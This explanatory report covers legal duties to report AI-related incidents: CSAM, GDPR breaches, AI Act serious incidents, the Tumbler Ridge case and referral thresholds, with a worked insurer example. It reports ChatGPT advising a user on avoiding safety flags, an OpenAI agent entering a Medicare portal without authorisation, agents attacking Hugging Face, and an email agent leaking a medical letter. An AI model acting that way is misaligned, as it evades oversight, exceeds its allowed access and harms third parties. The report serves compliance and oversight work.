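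| Data breach, GDPR Article 34 | A high risk to people is likely | The people affected | Without undue delay | What happened, likely consequences, remedies and a contact, in plain language | Yes |
| Serious incident, AI Act Article 73 | A high-risk AI system causes death or another serious harm | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or less for the worst cases | The facts and the suspected link to the system | Not in practice before December 2027 |
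| Emergency disclosure (US) | A good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury | A government authority | None, because it is voluntary | Only what relates to the emergency | Yes |

### Child sexual abuse material

Under section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code, a provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to NCMEC, which makes the report available to the police. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. A provider may choose whether to report an offence that someone only seems to be planning.

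The law doesn't require providers to search for this material. A company that never scanned its users' images would have little to report, so the number of reports depends heavily on how thoroughly each company searches. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

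Filing a report also creates a duty to preserve its contents for one year. The period was 90 days until Congress extended it in 2024. Unlike an ordinary legal hold, this duty doesn't depend on a lawsuit or a request from investigators.

These rules explain why OpenAI makes an exception to zero data retention for images flagged as possible abuse material. The statute doesn't directly require the company to keep these images, because the duty to report begins only when the provider knows about the material, and a flag alone doesn't count as knowledge. But nobody could confirm a flag if the image were deleted immediately.

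Under the exception, a mistaken flag could lead a stranger to look at a family's holiday photo, so a more precise detector also protects privacy. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* describes a detector that flagged 48% fewer images in early tests with partners while finding the same number of abusive ones. That would nearly double precision, though OpenAI has a stake in the result and early tests may not match ordinary use.

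Whether a customer also has to report depends on whether American law treats it as a provider of a communication or storage service. An insurer that runs a public chatbot should ask a lawyer about this before a case arises. OpenAI's November 2026 guidance for developers includes help with registering to report to NCMEC. In any country, a reviewer who finds an image of child sexual abuse should stop reading, lock the record and call the person responsible for these cases. The reviewer shouldn't copy or email the image, since that can be a crime.

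### Breaches of personal data

A personal data breach doesn't need a hacker. The GDPR's definition includes accidental disclosure, so an email to the wrong person counts.

The 72 hours begin when the controller becomes aware of the breach. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. A flag alone often doesn't provide that certainty, and the controller may take a short time to investigate. It can't leave the flag in a queue for three weeks and then claim that it has only just become aware of the breach.

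A controller that doesn't yet have all the facts can report them in stages, and one that misses the deadline has to explain why. Even if a breach poses too little risk to report, the controller must record it internally. A processor has to tell the controller about every breach, however minor, without undue delay. If the provider discovered that its own fault had exposed the insurer's logs, it would have to tell the insurer, which would decide whether it had to notify the regulator.

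Article 34 sets a higher threshold for telling the people affected, requiring it only when the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The controller doesn't have to contact them if strong encryption made the data unreadable or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. If the controller decides not to tell the people affected, the regulator can require it to.

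The Commission's Digital Omnibus would require organisations to report only high-risk breaches to the regulator, and would give them 96 hours to do so. The proposal is not yet law, so organisations still have to follow the stricter current rule.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act covers incidents in which a high-risk system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The system's developer must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption to critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. An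 organisation that uses the system must tell the developer immediately.

The developer can send an incomplete first report. Until it has informed the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Switching off a tool to stop further harm should be compatible with this rule if the developer first saves a copy of the configuration.

Article 73 probably has no practical effect until the high-risk duties that the 2026 amendments postponed start to apply. It is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may not have been postponed itself, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

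Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice for these companies allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Permission to warn the police

The US Stored Communications Act generally prohibits companies that carry or store people's communications from disclosing the contents. If a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay, the Act allows but does not require the company to give a government authority the communications that relate to the emergency.

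Congress passed the Act in 1986 with email and data storage in mind, and how far it covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled. The Act defines government authorities to include only American ones. If it does apply, its emergency exception therefore covers disclosure to the FBI more clearly than direct disclosure to Canadian police.

OpenAI (2026) uses almost the same test in its policy on government requests for user data. OpenAI received ten emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026. These figures count only government requests, so they don't show how often OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative.

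Canadian privacy law also leaves the decision to the company. According to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*, businesses "may" disclose personal information if they believe there is a risk of significant harm, but no rule requires them to.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 25 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The shooter killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home, and five students and an educator at the secondary school, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). The shooter then died by suicide.

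OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. In a letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that software detected the account in June 2025. People then reviewed whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They closed the account but did not refer it, because OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

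Better detection would not have changed this decision, because the software had already found the account and people had read the conversations. Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, called the failure "fundamentally a human error", as reported in Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*.

#### The staff debate

The account of what happened inside OpenAI comes from press reports, first in the Wall Street Journal. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leadership decided against it.

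OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the human review, the ban and the decision not to refer the case. Its letter doesn't mention a disagreement among staff. If the reports are accurate, some of the people who read the conversations thought the case met the threshold for referral, but managers interpreted the threshold more strictly.

#### After the shooting

OpenAI met a British Columbia official on 11 February, the day after the attack, to discuss possibly opening an office in Canada. Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) reports the province's statement that the company asked for a police contact on 12 February but didn't tell any member of the government that it might have evidence. The request suggests that OpenAI had no established contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). An organisation should find out whom to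 call before an emergency.

Closing the first account had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT. After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered a second account and shared it with the police. Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones who reviewed large parts of both accounts, reported in September that they contained long violent fantasies and discussions of weapons, and that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to avoid further flags. OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its software ever flagged the second account.

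#### What OpenAI changed

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer has to discuss a target, means and timing to be referred. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses to detect violence. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

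She also wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* notes that the company didn't answer when asked when the changes took effect. If OpenAI had relaxed the criteria before the shooting, it could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence and might have found the shooter's. Any organisation that lowers its threshold should recheck recent cases that fell just below the old one.

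Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Altman later apologised for the failure to alert the police, in a statement quoted by DW.

OpenAI's current public test for outside reporting, given in its April post on community safety, is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The test still includes the word "imminent", although OpenAI says it interprets the criteria flexibly. An outsider can't tell how a reviewer would treat a user who seems determined to hurt people but has no date in mind.

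#### The lawsuits

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California. They claim that the company's safety experts judged the account a credible risk of gun violence and that the company overruled them, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026).

On 21 September, British Columbia announced its own lawsuit, filed in federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP, that leadership refused, and that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". It also accuses the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, stresses that no court has tested these allegations. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school and mental health services and to release the conversations,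 according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it would keep working with governments and the police. It has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia because many of the witnesses and records are there.

Proving that a call would have prevented the attack is much harder than proving that nobody called. The police would have had to take a report from June 2025 seriously, find lawful grounds to act, and do something that still had an effect eight months later. They might have done all of that, or they might have visited once and closed the file.

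#### The Canadian bill

Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would be Canada's first law of this kind for chatbots. Section 51 of the bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would require emergency measures for "crisis intervention". These would cover cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* doesn't specify whether "emergency measures" means showing a helpline number or calling the police. A new regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, as Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms* explains. It could also fine companies that break the law up to C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Guidance would be easier to revise than a threshold written into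 the law, but also easier for a company to interpret narrowly.

The bill isn't law yet. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November, with further stages in the House and Senate to follow. Collins' *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* (2026) reports that Miller was still considering amendments when he appeared before the committee on 1 December.

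### How low should the threshold be?

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, an average of more than two a day. The figure comes from its post of 30 October 2026, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The post doesn't break the figure down by country or outcome, or compare it with an earlier quarter. OpenAI plans to publish its first community safety report in early 2027.

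Two hundred referrals is a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, that would be one referral for every 2.5 million people. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that is too few or too many, because the figure doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous or how many dangerous people OpenAI did not refer.

#### The case for a lower threshold

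A missed attack can kill several people, while a mistaken referral usually does much less harm. If a referral has even a modest chance of preventing a shooting, the company should accept a good number of mistaken referrals.

The police can also check things that a provider can't. They may know that someone owns a gun or has threatened a neighbour, or that officers have visited the home before. An officer who already has a file on the person might recognise a danger in a conversation that seems ambiguous to a reviewer in San Francisco. If the provider waits until the conversation alone proves the danger, it relies on one source of evidence when the police may have others.

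Requiring a threat to be imminent before reporting it works particularly badly when a company is about to close the account. Someone who plans an attack for eight months is not an imminent threat for most of that time, and after the ban the company may never see the later stages of the planning. The shooter's second account shows that banned users sometimes come back, but a company can't rely on recognising them.

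Referrals attract bad publicity and may drive users away, so a company has a commercial incentive to define danger narrowly. This is another reason not to trust a high threshold. Solomon complained that ministers didn't understand what was "in the black box" of OpenAI's enforcement threshold.

#### The case against

Because real attackers are rare, a lower reporting threshold would mostly add people who were never going to hurt anyone, such as novelists, teenagers repeating a violent song, and people horrified by their own intrusive thoughts.

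A police visit can do serious harm to someone who has been wrongly reported. Officers who expect an armed attacker may arrive with weapons drawn, and someone in a mental health crisis may react badly. A teenager could lose friends or a place at school even if the police find nothing. Someone could also cause a false report deliberately by getting into another person's account and typing threats there.

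People may also stop confiding in chatbots, which could be a loss if a conversation would have calmed someone down or persuaded them to see a doctor. A person planning violence can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation, so a low threshold for reporting might drive away the people it was meant to catch. Nobody has measured how large these effects are for police referrals.

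In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) objects that a legal duty to spot dangerous users would require companies to monitor private exchanges. Canada's earlier online harms bill, which never became law, exempted private messages and didn't generally require companies to search for harmful content. The government added these limits after critics said its previous plan would encourage surveillance and rapid reports to the police.

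Geist's objection is strong against a duty to scan everything but weaker against a duty to report what reviewers have already found, because OpenAI was already scanning ChatGPT conversations when it found the shooter's account. American law on child abuse material makes the same distinction by requiring reports but not searches. The flaw in this compromise is that a company can avoid the duty by looking less.

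Fines could also lead companies to refer too many people. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association warns that platforms would suppress lawful speech to avoid fines under Bill C-34, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. By the same reasoning, a company that is fined for each missed threat but not penalised for mistaken referrals would refer almost everyone.

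Tumbler Ridge may be a misleading guide, because everyone now reads those conversations knowing what happened next. OpenAI may have banned hundreds of other accounts for equally alarming conversations whose owners never hurt anyone. Without that number, we can't say how much harm a reporting rule strict enough to catch this shooter would have done to other users. Solomon made a similar point, saying that "hard cases make bad laws".

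#### A better test

The best change would probably be to drop imminence as a separate requirement and keep credibility. A reviewer could look for signs beyond violent words, such as a named target, access to a weapon, practical preparation or a return to the same plan after a ban. One of these signs might justify a closer look, and several might justify a referral, even if the user has not mentioned a date.

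A provider can also notify someone other than the police. OpenAI announced in April that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive notifications. Since July, it has told parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account for violating its rules on violence. Telling a parent can help, but it could make things worse if the parent is the person in danger. The reviewer should check for that before sending anything.

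A referral should contain the passages that show the threat, enough information to find the person, and anything that points to an innocent explanation. For example, officers who know that the user writes crime fiction are less likely to arrive expecting a gunman. The rest of the chat history should stay with the provider unless the police obtain legal authority for it.

Managers should write down their reasons when they overrule a reviewer who wants to call the police, and someone not responsible for the product should check a sample of these decisions. The provider should also ask the police what they found, because a count of, say, 200 referrals is more useful if the public also knows how many led officers to a real threat.

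### When the model caused the incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported this to the Australian government in September. It is unclear whether the agent saw any patient's records, so the incident is better evidence of slow reporting than of a health data leak.

If the owner of a system remains unaware of an intrusion for three months, the weakness that let the agent in may stay open to others during that time. If the portal kept its access logs for only 60 days, the June entries would be gone by September, and nobody could check the company's account of the incident against an independent record.

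Breach laws don't deal well with this situation. Australia's scheme gives an organisation up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach. If serious harm is likely, the organisation must then notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. These duties fall on the organisation that holds the data. An agency that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't assess it, and the company whose agent gained access may have no duty to report it, even though the company's log contains the best evidence.

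California's law on the most powerful AI models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law's definition of these incidents mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so an agent that opened a government portal without hurting anyone would probably not qualify.

Sometimes the company doesn't know about the incident either. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, points out that OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had by then made the attack public. Reporting deadlines can't fix this delay, because they usually start when the company becomes aware of the incident. Companies need to monitor their own agents in tests as closely as they monitor customers' agents.

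Once a company knows about the access, it should tell the affected organisation without waiting to work out why the model acted as it did. Explaining a model's behaviour can take weeks, and waiting for a full explanation leaves the victim exposed. To secure its system, the victim mainly needs to know when the access happened, which account or address the agent used, and what the agent opened or changed.

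In September, OpenAI promised to disclose unauthorised actions by its models even if they harmed nobody, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. It published six new cases, none with significant consequences. This improves what the public learns, but publishing an incident doesn't ensure that the victim is warned promptly, and OpenAI still decides what counts as an incident.

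### The reports the insurer owes

The insurer has to tell its data protection regulator about the medical letter. The agent disclosed a colleague's diagnosis to a customer who had no right to see it, so the insurer can't reasonably say that a risk to the colleague is unlikely.

Suppose software confirmed at 9 a.m. on Monday that an email containing a medical letter had gone to an outside address, and the reviewer confirmed delivery at 3 p.m. It is safer for the insurer to count from 9 a.m. and report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, though it could argue that it became aware at 3 p.m. The insurer shouldn't delay the report to wait for the second reader or an explanation of the agent's choice.

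The first report could be short and say that the agent sent one employee's medical letter to one customer, that the insurer has switched off email to outside addresses and asked the recipient to delete the letter, and that staff are checking 39 other conversations in which the agent used an unapproved address. The insurer should also include the likely consequences for the employee and the data protection officer's contact details. The regulator doesn't need the employee's name, the letter or the conversation. If staff find more leaks in the other 39 conversations, the insurer can update the report.

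Article 34 probably also requires the insurer to tell the colleague. Disclosing a serious diagnosis to a stranger can cause distress and discrimination, and a customer has no professional duty to keep it secret. The insurer should tell her even if the customer quickly confirms that he deleted the email unread. It might argue that the deletion removed the high risk, but she may know something it doesn't, such as that the customer is her neighbour.

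| Other possible report | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Not owed | The email agent is probably not high-risk, and the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet |
| Police | No | The finding is agent error, with no sign of a crime or of danger to anyone's life |
| NCMEC | No | The record contains no abuse material |
| Financial regulator | Probably not owed | EU insurers must report major IT incidents, and one misdirected letter is very unlikely to count as major |
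| AI provider | Voluntary, but sensible | Engineers can use the sequence of tool calls to look for the same fault elsewhere, without the letter |

An American health insurer would have different deadlines if the letter came from a claims file. HIPAA would normally require it to tell the colleague without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affected fewer than 500 people, the insurer would have until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to tell the federal health department.
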